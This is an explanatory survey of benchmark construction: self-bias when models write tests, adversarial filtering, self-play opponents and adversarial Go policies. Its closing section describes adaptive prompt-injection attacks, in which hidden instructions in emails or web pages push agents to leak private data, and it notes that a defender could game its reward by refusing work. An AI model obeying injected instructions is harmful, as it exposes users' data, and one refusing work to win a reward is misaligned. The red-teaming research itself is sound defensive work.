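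A filter can also put the model that wrote the test at a disadvantage. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes puzzles about faults in a passage, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. A second model checks each puzzle and a third attempts it. If the third model succeeds, the first writes a harder version, and the puzzle normally enters the test once the third model fails. If the same model writes and attempts the puzzles, the test will collect puzzles that this model has already failed.

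Whether self-favouring is a fault depends on what the test is for. Questions that only the model that wrote them can answer are useful for finding out what each model does unusually well, as long as the questions are sound. They reveal real differences in ability that others might never think to test. The same questions are misleading in an overall ranking, because nobody knows how often such tasks come up in practice.

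In a contest, models' advantages on their own questions can cancel out. Suppose each of six models gains 12 points on the questions it wrote. If every model contributes 50 questions, each gains 2 points overall and the order doesn't change. But if one model gets only 10 questions accepted, it gains less than half a point while the others gain 2.3. A rule meant to keep out bad questions can therefore lower a model's ranking as a solver. Excluding each model's answers to its own questions from the ranking would prevent this.

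### What the remedies leave behind

Yuan and colleagues tried several remedies, separately and together, on the two original subjects and on commonsense reasoning. The starting values differ from the earlier averages because the reference models in this experiment came from a larger group of 16.

| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
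| Authors share their lists of topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Authors reword one another's questions | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Authors revise reference answers after seeing other models' answers | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with the tests pooled | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, pooled with unequal weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Pooling the tests made by far the biggest difference. The full method also brought the results closer to those of human-made benchmarks.

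#### Pooling authors

Much of the benefit of pooling comes from dilution. With seven authors, only a seventh of the questions are a model's own, so a self-bias of 0.10 would fall to about 0.014. The measured self-bias with seven authors and equal weights was lower, at 0.008, probably because each author's advantage on its own questions is partly offset by the others' advantage on theirs. With three authors, the measured self-bias was 0.031.

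The unequal weights are meant to reduce the influence of the most biased authors. The method starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the pooled test. It then raises the weight of each author whose test gives results similar to the pool's, lowers the rest, and repeats until the weights settle. With three authors, this reduced self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. The method also penalises any author whose test differs for a good reason, such as covering a skill that the others neglect.

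A model that joins later has no questions of its own in the pool, so it is at a small disadvantage to the models that wrote them. Pooling also can't remove mistakes that those models share. On one leaderboard of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some agreement is expected because certain wrong options are more tempting. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers, so having the best available models write the questions may leave more shared mistakes.

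*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that level, averaging the three models' predictions would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

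#### Rewording and new reference answers

Having models reword one another's questions reduced self-bias by about a tenth in mathematics and hardly at all in the other subjects. A small effect is unsurprising because wording was the smallest cause of the bias, and rewording leaves the questions' topics and wrong answers unchanged. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues warn that the rewording model may add its own bias. It may also accidentally change a question's meaning, which would make its answer wrong.

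More surprisingly, revising the reference answers reduced self-bias by only 8%, even though wrong answers accounted for 67% of the combined effects in mathematics. This is probably because few answers were corrected. With all the changes to individual questions in place, the share of correct reference answers in mathematics, as judged by o3-mini, rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so only about one mistake in eight disappeared. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share fell from 90.0% to 89.1%. The model that wrote the test was given the other models' answers and reasoning, but still chose the final answer.

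Giving the decision to another model should help more, especially if that model comes from a different developer. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tests whether a second model can correct judgements distorted by misleading cues. When Qwen2.5-72B was given false appeals to authority, a checker from the same family raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the same-family checker on three of the four kinds of misleading cue. Letting a program decide is better still where it can calculate the answer.

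#### Filtering for variety

Since a model seems to benefit when the texts it wrote are similar, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tried keeping only the most varied ones. From each model's 200 texts in Aymara and in Bemba, they selected the 50 least like the rest and compared them with the 50 most alike and with 50 chosen at random.

| Texts kept | Gemini, writing only | GPT, writing only | Claude, writing only | Gemini, writing and grading | GPT, writing and grading | Claude, writing and grading |
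|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The filter removed Claude's bias as a writer and reduced that of the other two by about a fifth compared with random selection. But it hardly changed the results for GPT and Claude when they also graded, because it doesn't correct for a grader's preferences. It also discards three out of four texts.

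#### Excluding the author

Excluding a model's answers to problems it wrote removes the direct advantage it gets from having written them. The models are then scored on different sets of problems, which a rating method such as the Rasch model can correct for. Wrong reference answers can still lower the other models' scores, so the reference answers need checking as well.

A stricter option is to use a model only to test others. When Gemini, GPT and Claude wrote and graded Bemba tests for three weaker open models, they all ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. This works when the tested models differ clearly in ability. It doesn't work for comparing the best models, because no other model of the same strength is left to write the test.

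### Models from the same developer

In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 at low effort attempts the 30 problems that GPT-5.4 wrote at high effort. Five of the 19 contestants come from OpenAI, so 120 of the 540 problems each of them attempts (22%) were written by other OpenAI contestants. DeepSeek has only one contestant, so none of the problems it attempts come from another DeepSeek model.

Evidence that models do better on tests written by their own model family is weak. Zheng and colleagues compared each family's accuracy on its own computer science questions with its accuracy on other families' questions. The differences ranged from 2.6 percentage points higher for GPT to 9.1 points lower for Claude, with Qwen 3.1 points lower. They point out that some families may write harder questions. This seems to explain Qwen's result, because all the models together scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's questions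 than on the others. The models scored only about 3 points lower on Claude's questions, so difficulty explains about a third of Claude's gap. Even after accounting for difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only Claude model in the comparison, seemed to do worse on its own test.

Tests of code generation also show little advantage for models from the family that wrote them. In an experiment in *DevBench* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 tasks. The same-family advantage was small and not statistically significant after correction for differences such as programming language and the strength of the tested model. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to build its test and expected a slight advantage for that family. But one checking step helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3.

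Some models favour answers from their own family when they grade a test. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average of 79.9 points and other answers 70.9, while DeepSeek models showed almost no difference. Some of OpenAI's gap may reflect better answers, but *Play Favorites* (2025) corrects for quality and still finds that GPT and Claude graders favour their own families, though Llama and Mistral graders do not. The bias persists in newer models but may be smaller. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families, but this didn't substantially change how the models compared.

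Excluding a grader's whole family, as Auto-Arena does, therefore makes sense, but excluding relatives as solvers is less urgent. If GPT-5.4 at low effort gained 2.6 percentage points on its relatives' problems, its overall solve rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. In MathDuels, that corresponds to perhaps 10 to 20 rating points, which could only reorder contestants whose ratings are already close. The organisers could check the effect by recalculating the ratings without any model's attempts at problems written by models from the same developer.

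A shared developer is also an imperfect sign that models are related. *AutoCodeBench* notes that developers increasingly train their models on the output of other companies' models, which makes family bias harder to measure. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case in two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Contest organisers already have every contestant's answers, so they could look for pairs of models that make unusually similar mistakes and exclude them from each other's problems, whichever companies made them.

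## Why a set aimed at one model treats that model unfairly

A model tends to do well on a test it wrote and badly on a test aimed at it. This happens even when every task is sound, because a test aimed at one model includes the tasks that model fails and leaves out the ones it solves.

Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks, and their mistakes are unrelated. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 tasks that A fails. A scores 0% on this set, while B solves about 160 of the 200, or 80%. If the researcher had kept B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed. Even a weaker model that solves 700 of the original tasks would score about 70% on the set aimed at A.

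The size of the effect depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. If B also fails 100 of the 200 tasks, it scores 50%. If it fails all 200, it scores zero, as A does. The set therefore also disadvantages models that resemble A.

Some of A's failures may also be bad luck. Suppose A always solves 700 of the tasks and solves each of the other 300 a third of the time. It fails about 200 on its first attempt. A second attempt at those 200 would raise its score on them from 0% to 33%, still far below B's 80%.

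### How AFLite filters a dataset

AFLite is a widely studied method of adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, examined it in detail. It is meant to remove examples that models can solve by a shortcut. In natural language inference, for instance, a model can often guess the label from the second sentence without reading the passage. AFLite works in four steps:

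1. Train the target model briefly on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Run the model on every other example and record its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before its answer.
2. Split the examples at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part, and have it predict the labels in the other. Do this for many random splits.
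3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. If 40 classifiers predicted an example's label and 36 were right, its score is 0.9.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only above a set threshold. Return to step 2 with the rest, and stop when few examples exceed the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size.

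Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Facebook, to filter SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs. The filter cut the training data from 550,000 examples to 182,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. The filter does seem to have removed real shortcuts, because training on the filtered data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 28% to 46% on a separate test, in which sentences repeat a run of words from the passage but do not follow from it. However, RoBERTa was both the filter's target and a model tested on the filtered set, so part of the 30-point drop may come from selecting examples that were hard for RoBERTa in particular.

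### Eighteen targets on four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of target matters. They used each of 18 language models of the time as both a target and a solver. Two of their datasets, MNLI and SNLI, cover natural language inference with three possible labels. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They adapted AFLite to filter test examples while training its weak classifiers only on training examples. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples.

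Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. On the multiple-choice sets, though, most models still scored far above chance.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of target, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues consider noise a possible explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the change. If 18 scores are spread evenly between 35% and 45%, neighbouring models are 0.6 points apart, while each score on a test of 1,000 examples would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

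Almost every model dropped in the ranking, often by several places, when Phang and colleagues filtered the test with the same pretrained model. No model rose, and the only ones that didn't drop were the weakest, which had no room to fall. Noise does not explain this pattern, because random reshuffling would have pushed the top models down but lifted some of the weaker ones.

Filtering also favoured examples on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each example in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree. The stronger the target, the less people agreed on the examples that survived. If three people chose one label and two chose another, a model that agrees with the two is marked wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest asking models to predict the distribution of human answers instead of scoring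 the models against the majority label.

According to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), even a careful human annotator could, in an extreme case, score 0% on an adversarial test. The paper also criticises researchers who cite low scores on such tests as evidence of general failures without mentioning how the examples were chosen.

### People writing against a live model

When people write new examples against a live model, the target is still at a disadvantage, though the evidence suggests a smaller one. In Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers wrote sentences to mislead the target and saw its probabilities for each label after every try. They had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. The first-round target was BERT, an older model from Google. In the other two rounds, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random each time, so that writers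 could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

The table compares BERT and RoBERTa after training on the same ordinary data, SNLI and MNLI.

| Test | Target | BERT's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | None | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

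RoBERTa did better than BERT on the ordinary tests but worse on both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. The RoBERTa model in the table had less training data than the ones targeted, so the disadvantage extended to a similar model that was not a target. But BERT also scored below the 33% expected from guessing in these rounds, so most of the difficulty was not specific to RoBERTa.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern with more models. In rounds 2 and 3, most scored close to chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. But only two of their models had been targets in this kind of collection, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

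In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected three sets of 12,000 reading questions, one each to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an older, simpler model called BiDAF. The sets are known together as AdversarialQA. A writer asked a question about a passage and highlighted the answer. The question succeeded if the model's answer shared too few words with the highlighted one.

Each target scored 0% on its own set, counting only exact matches. Bartolo and colleagues then retrained the targets on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies scored 10.7% (BiDAF), 19.7% (BERT) and 15.7% (RoBERTa). Some of the original wrong answers were therefore due to chance differences in a single training run.

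Bartolo and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa on all three sets and ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 2.1 points higher than BERT on the questions aimed at BiDAF and 3.0 points higher on those aimed at BERT, but 1.4 points lower on those aimed at RoBERTa. With 1,000 test questions in each set, differences this small could be due to chance, but their direction fits the selection effect.

### Skills that disappear from the test

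Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main concern is that keeping only those examples can reduce coverage of the task. If the target model has mastered negation, for example, this filter will remove most examples that test negation. A later model that handles negation badly will then lose few points, even though negation is part of the task.

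Bowman and Dahl also warn that such a test rewards models for being different from the target, whether or not they are better. A developer could raise a new model's score by avoiding the target's training data, because the model would then make different mistakes, and the test contains few examples that would reveal them.

Bowman and Dahl recommend ordinary benchmarks with better design, more careful labelling and more examples. The number of examples needed rises as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% and going from 98% to 98.1% both remove one error in twenty, but the smaller gain is much harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as many examples. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about twelve times as many, which is still expensive.

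Kiela and colleagues respond to similar objections in their Dynabench paper. They argue that a model's worst cases matter more than its average performance if people will rely on it in critical systems. They would evaluate models on every round of collection and on good fixed benchmarks, to keep old skills in the test. They would also target several different kinds of model and combine adversarial examples with ordinary ones. They accept that they cannot account for future models and can only assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in.

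Adding ordinary examples can fully correct the bias on average. In the opening example, the researcher could keep the 200 tasks that A failed, add a random 40 of the 800 it solved, and count each of those 40 as 20 tasks. The expected scores of A and B would both return to 80%. But B's score would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2.6 points on a random sample of 240 tasks. When the models' mistakes are unrelated, filtering with A therefore makes the test measure B less precisely.

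There is better evidence that adversarial collection can cover a task when the target model keeps changing. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten passages over 20 rounds. One group wrote without a target model, another against a fixed one, and a third against one that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers trained a model on each group's sentences and tested it on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without a target.

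Ordinary collection gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by the end, the model trained on examples written against the changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. The examples written against the changing target were also the most varied, with a similarity score of 39.5, compared with 41.2 for ordinary examples and 41.9 for those written against the fixed target. The reduction in errors was smaller for a different model, ALBERT, and did not extend to tests based on other passages.

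This partly answers the objection about coverage, but Wallace and colleagues were collecting training data and did not test whether the examples would rank models fairly. They used ordinary examples to compare their own models.

### Filtering with current models

AFLite needs access to a model's internal representations, which developers of commercial models usually do not provide. More recent projects mostly filter on the models' answers instead. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example, a set of 2,500 academic questions written by experts. Several leading models attempted each question before human reviewers saw it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for review.

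When the set came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call such low scores "partially by design" and attribute the models' remaining correct answers to randomness. They warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The filter also lets through faulty questions that look hard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the set.

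*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests filtering on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for judges in Ukraine. Some could be answered from the four options alone, perhaps because only one sounded like real law. To remove them, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and rejected any question it answered correctly at least five times.

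The filter kept 8,128 questions. Without seeing the question, Haiku now chose correctly 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 still chose correctly 51.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Ovcharov then compared each model's score with the score it would get just from favouring certain positions, such as option A. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four still did substantially better than this: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other 14 were at most 3.1 points above it. Much of the problem therefore remained for stronger models, even though Haiku's score no longer showed it.

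Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also seemed to lose more from the filter. Across 12 models, the correlation between agreement with Haiku and the drop in score from rejected to kept questions was 0.892. Most of that came from Llama 3.1 8B, which answered A almost every time. Without that model, the correlation was 0.577 across 11 models, which is barely consistent with no relationship.

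Haiku's disadvantage may be limited to the behaviour that the filter selected on. On the normal version of the test, with the question visible, Haiku scored 57.5% on a sample of kept questions and 80.5% on a sample of rejected ones, a difference of 23 points. Three models that took no part in the filtering had larger differences, so there is little sign that the filter was especially unfair to Haiku on that version.

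### Pools of target models

Using several targets spreads the disadvantage among them, but the result depends on the rule for combining the targets. The table extends the opening example to three targets and one outside model. Each of the four models solves 800 of the 1,000 tasks, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Tasks that the researcher keeps | Number kept | Score of each target | Score of the outside model |
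|---|---|---|---|
| Those that all three targets fail | 8 | 0% | 80% |
| Those that at least one target fails | 488 | 59% | 80% |
| 200 failures from each target, counting repeats | 600 | 53% | 80% |

The last two rules allow a fair comparison among the targets, but they make the outside model appear much better than all of them. The outside model's lead would usually be smaller with real models, because they share many mistakes. A pool spreads the disadvantage among its members without removing it, and any later model will be an outsider.

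*Humanity's Last Exam* applies the strictest rule to its short-answer questions. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which uses models to write questions from scientific findings, discards a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer it correctly. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, uses two models from different families and accepts a question if their answers cover at most 60% of a checklist on average over five attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky attempt, and the 60% limit allows tasks that the models partly solve.

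*APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be clearly separated. It grouped the tasks by scenario and kept the scenarios on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest on average. Comparisons among those three should be reasonably fair, but a model from another developer probably has an advantage.

Researchers can look for such an advantage by comparing models from the targets' families with other models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five families used for filtering with three outside models (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). With only three outside models, a difference between the groups could mean that those three are safer or less safe than the rest. It would help to test all the models on a random sample of unfiltered questions too, because filtering bias should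 make the difference between the groups change from one set of questions to the other.

Phang and colleagues suggest that a varied pool of models might make rankings more stable, but note that it would take much more compute. A varied pool also would not solve the problem of ambiguous examples, which tended to remain in the test whichever target model they tried.

Equal quotas can also hide differences in how often targets show bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that searches separately for questions that reveal social bias in each target, aiming for 50 per target for each attribute, such as race. When the quotas are filled, a target that shows bias once in 100 questions contributes as many questions as one that shows it once in ten. Some targets showed so little bias that the search stopped after 20 rounds without filling their quotas.

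Counting the attempts needed to find each confirmed failure would measure that difference. Bowman and Dahl suggest comparing models this way in occasional adversarial competitions, alongside regular tests on ordinary benchmarks. Each model then gets its own search for failures, so nobody has to rank the models on questions chosen to defeat only some of them.

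## Tests against an opponent trained by self-play

Searching for each model's failures separately means that the models no longer share a list of problems. A test can go further and replace the problems with an opponent that reacts to what the model does. The opponent might be a program that learned a game by playing itself, another language model, or an attacker trained to cause mistakes. The win rate then depends on the opponent as much as on the model.

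### Games that a model invents

To build gg-bench, a set of generated games, Verma and colleagues had o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, along with a program to run each game and a description of its possible moves. This cost $1,162. In one game, Isolation, the players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Neither may claim a square next to one that either player already holds, and a player with no legal move loses.

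A separate agent then learns each game through a million steps of self-play. It starts by making random moves against a random player, and later makes fewer random moves and plays against earlier versions of itself. During the test, it also plays out 100 continuations before each move and picks the move that leads to the most wins.

Only 126 games passed the filters. Most of the filters removed games whose programs crashed, never ended or needed too much computing power. The last one checked that a good player could beat the opponent. Verma and colleagues saved four versions of each agent during training and had every pair play six matches. They kept a game only if one version beat another in more than 80% of their matches. The loser of the most one-sided pair became the opponent in the benchmark, so language models don't face the best agent that the training produced.

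Six matches per pair are too few for this check. If a coin toss decided every match, each pair would have a 22% chance of finishing 5–1 or 6–0, and at least one of the six pairs would do so 77% of the time. That would be enough for the game to pass, although no player could expect to win more than half its matches. About 12% of the final games are mainly games of chance, so some may have passed by luck.

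Isolation has a different weakness. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side of the line. A model that finds this trick wins every match it starts, however well the self-play agent plays, so a high win rate can come from the trick alone.

The filters also changed the mix of games. Combat games fell from 31% of the original games to 9% of the final set, while number games rose from 20% to 37%, probably because they are easier to program correctly. Verma and colleagues played ten of the final games themselves and found that every program followed its rulebook. This is reassuring, but as many as a quarter of the games in the final set could still have faults.

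Each language model played 30 matches of every game. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B won between 7.4% and 9.5% of their matches. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. The margins of error are about 3 points in the first group and 6 in the second, so the test separates the two groups but doesn't rank the models within them. The model that wrote the games, o1, came first, but its lead is too small to be evidence of self-bias.

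Nobody seems to have published gg-bench scores for newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to what models can do now. Cost may be one reason for the lack of newer scores, since testing o1 cost $2,547.

Verma and colleagues expect stronger models to write harder games, which would let researchers renew the benchmark by running the process again. When GPT-4o wrote the games, only 10 of 1,000 were kept, and eight of those were versions of tic-tac-toe. The comparison shows that o1 wrote more varied games that worked, but not that its games were harder.

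### Models as opponents

If language models start to beat such agents almost every time, they can play one another instead. *ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this with seven games, including chess, poker, debate and a mathematics quiz. In the quiz, one model receives a number and has to write a question with that answer. The opponent gets the question only if the first model can then solve it without seeing the number. A faulty question can still get through if the first model makes the same mistake when writing the question and when solving it.

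The published ratings cover only Llama 3 models, in chess and debate. Larger models generally did better, except that Llama 3.3 70B beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in debate. A jury of language models scores the debates, so that result also depends on the jury's scoring preferences.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger contest of the same name on Kaggle, Google's competition platform. It reports results in chess, poker and the bluffing game Werewolf for leading models as of February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. Poker needs far more play because luck decides many hands. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, swapping cards the second time so that both models had the same luck.

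In chess, Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1325, GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The 392-point gap between the first two means Gemini should score about 90% against GPT-5.2. All three were among their developers' best models at the time, so success at one game is a weak guide to general ability. The ratings are relative, with the lowest-rated model fixed at zero. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models play the chess program Stockfish at several strength levels to connect the ratings to an outside scale.

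A ranking based on contests between models can't saturate, because the opponents improve along with the models, but only a fixed opponent, such as Stockfish, can show whether the models have progressed.

Playing against an opponent also tests whether a model can turn a winning position into a win, which a list of positions does not. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), 12 leading models played Chinese chess endgames against a defending program, starting from positions that a search program had found to be winning. Over 8,568 attempts, the models chose the right first move more often than they won. Their rate of success in at least one of three attempts overstated how reliably they could win, as did their success in simulations they wrote themselves.

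How hard the opponent searches matters as well, as the win rates in AdvPlan-Bench showed. For each plan, Kapanova and colleagues also calculate its advantage over the best reply that the opponent draws, which is

(quality of the plan − quality of the reply + 2) / 4

so a value of 0.5 means that the two are equally good.

| Replies the opponent can choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
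| Average advantage of the plan | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.480 |

The same plans look better than the replies when the opponent draws one or two, and worse when it draws four or more. Which opponent looks stronger also depends on how success is measured. A scripted stand-in for a language model left the plans an advantage of 0.496, so by this formula it was a weaker opponent than the best of eight. But the plans won only 70% of simulated contests against it, compared with 82% against the best of eight. None of these contests used a real language model.

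### Go programs and their blind spots

An opponent trained by self-play can be extremely strong on average and still have a serious weakness. Go programs trained this way have beaten human champions, and KataGo, the strongest open-source one, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary that played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move.

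KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones that forms a ring is in danger, and the adversary exploits this mistake to capture the group. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The adversary is otherwise a weak player, so its results form a cycle that a single rating can't represent.

KataGo's millions of self-play games hadn't exposed the mistake, probably because both players shared it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs and then trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

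| Repair | Against earlier adversaries | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play that starts from examples of the ring attack | Never lost to the original one | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Beat all the earlier ones | Lost 90% of games to one and 81% to another |
| A different type of neural network | – | Still lost to ring attacks |

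The second repair best shows why a program should be tested against adversaries it did not train against. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, so tests against only its training adversaries would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program, and it won 81% of games. It used a variation of the same ring attack that people would find easy to handle.

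The repairs helped somewhat. When the program from the second repair searched 65,536 positions per move, the last adversary from the training rounds won only 42% of games. New adversaries also needed more training to beat a program that searched more. A robustness score for a Go program therefore needs to be reported with at least two other numbers: the computing power spent training the adversary and the amount of search the program could use.

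Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits has little incentive to explore positions that neither player would choose. The agents in gg-bench learned in much the same way, with far less training, so they probably have weaknesses too. A model could beat them by finding one, or lose to them despite a better general understanding of the game.

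### Attackers that look for prompt injections

Prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads. They might, for example, tell the agent to send private data to a stranger. A fixed list of attacks is a poor test of resistance because real attackers adapt to the defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts how adaptive attackers in 2025 raised the attack success rate against twelve defences from almost zero to more than 90%.

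OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the attacker and a group of defenders learn from each other. In each round, the software gives a defender an ordinary task and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red can test attacks before submitting one. It earns a reward if the submitted attack succeeds, and the defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If the defender didn't have to complete the task, it could earn the reward by refusing to work.

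An invalid attack, such as one that changes material a real attacker couldn't reach, earns nothing. Programs and language models check validity automatically. The rule serves the same purpose as the check for faulty problems in MathDuels, since an attacker that could alter anything would always win, and no one could learn anything about the defender from its successes.

#### Attackers that settle on one tactic

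Wallace and colleagues first tried training with a single defender, but the attacker often converged on a narrow set of tactics. Training with many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged it to find each one's weakness. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then tested the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

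*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same problem in a related setting, in which users try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The paper compares this method with an attacker trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the fixed defender.

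An attacker that relies mostly on one tactic makes a misleading test. If 86% of its attacks use the same tactic, a defender that blocks that tactic will resist at least 86% of the attacks, even if it is defenceless against everything else. Reporting resistance separately for each tactic would reveal this.

#### What OpenAI held back for testing

GPT-Red also supplied training data for GPT-5.6, so testing GPT-5.6 on the same attacks would have measured memory as much as robustness. Wallace and colleagues therefore held data out of training in three ways. They measured how often each attack in a set worked over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset in each broad domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of coding agents, which work with files and software tools.

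They also used human-written attacks from a public competition in late 2025 and had GPT-Red create new attacks against each model in scenarios from the same competition.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-back attacks, datasets and domain | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |

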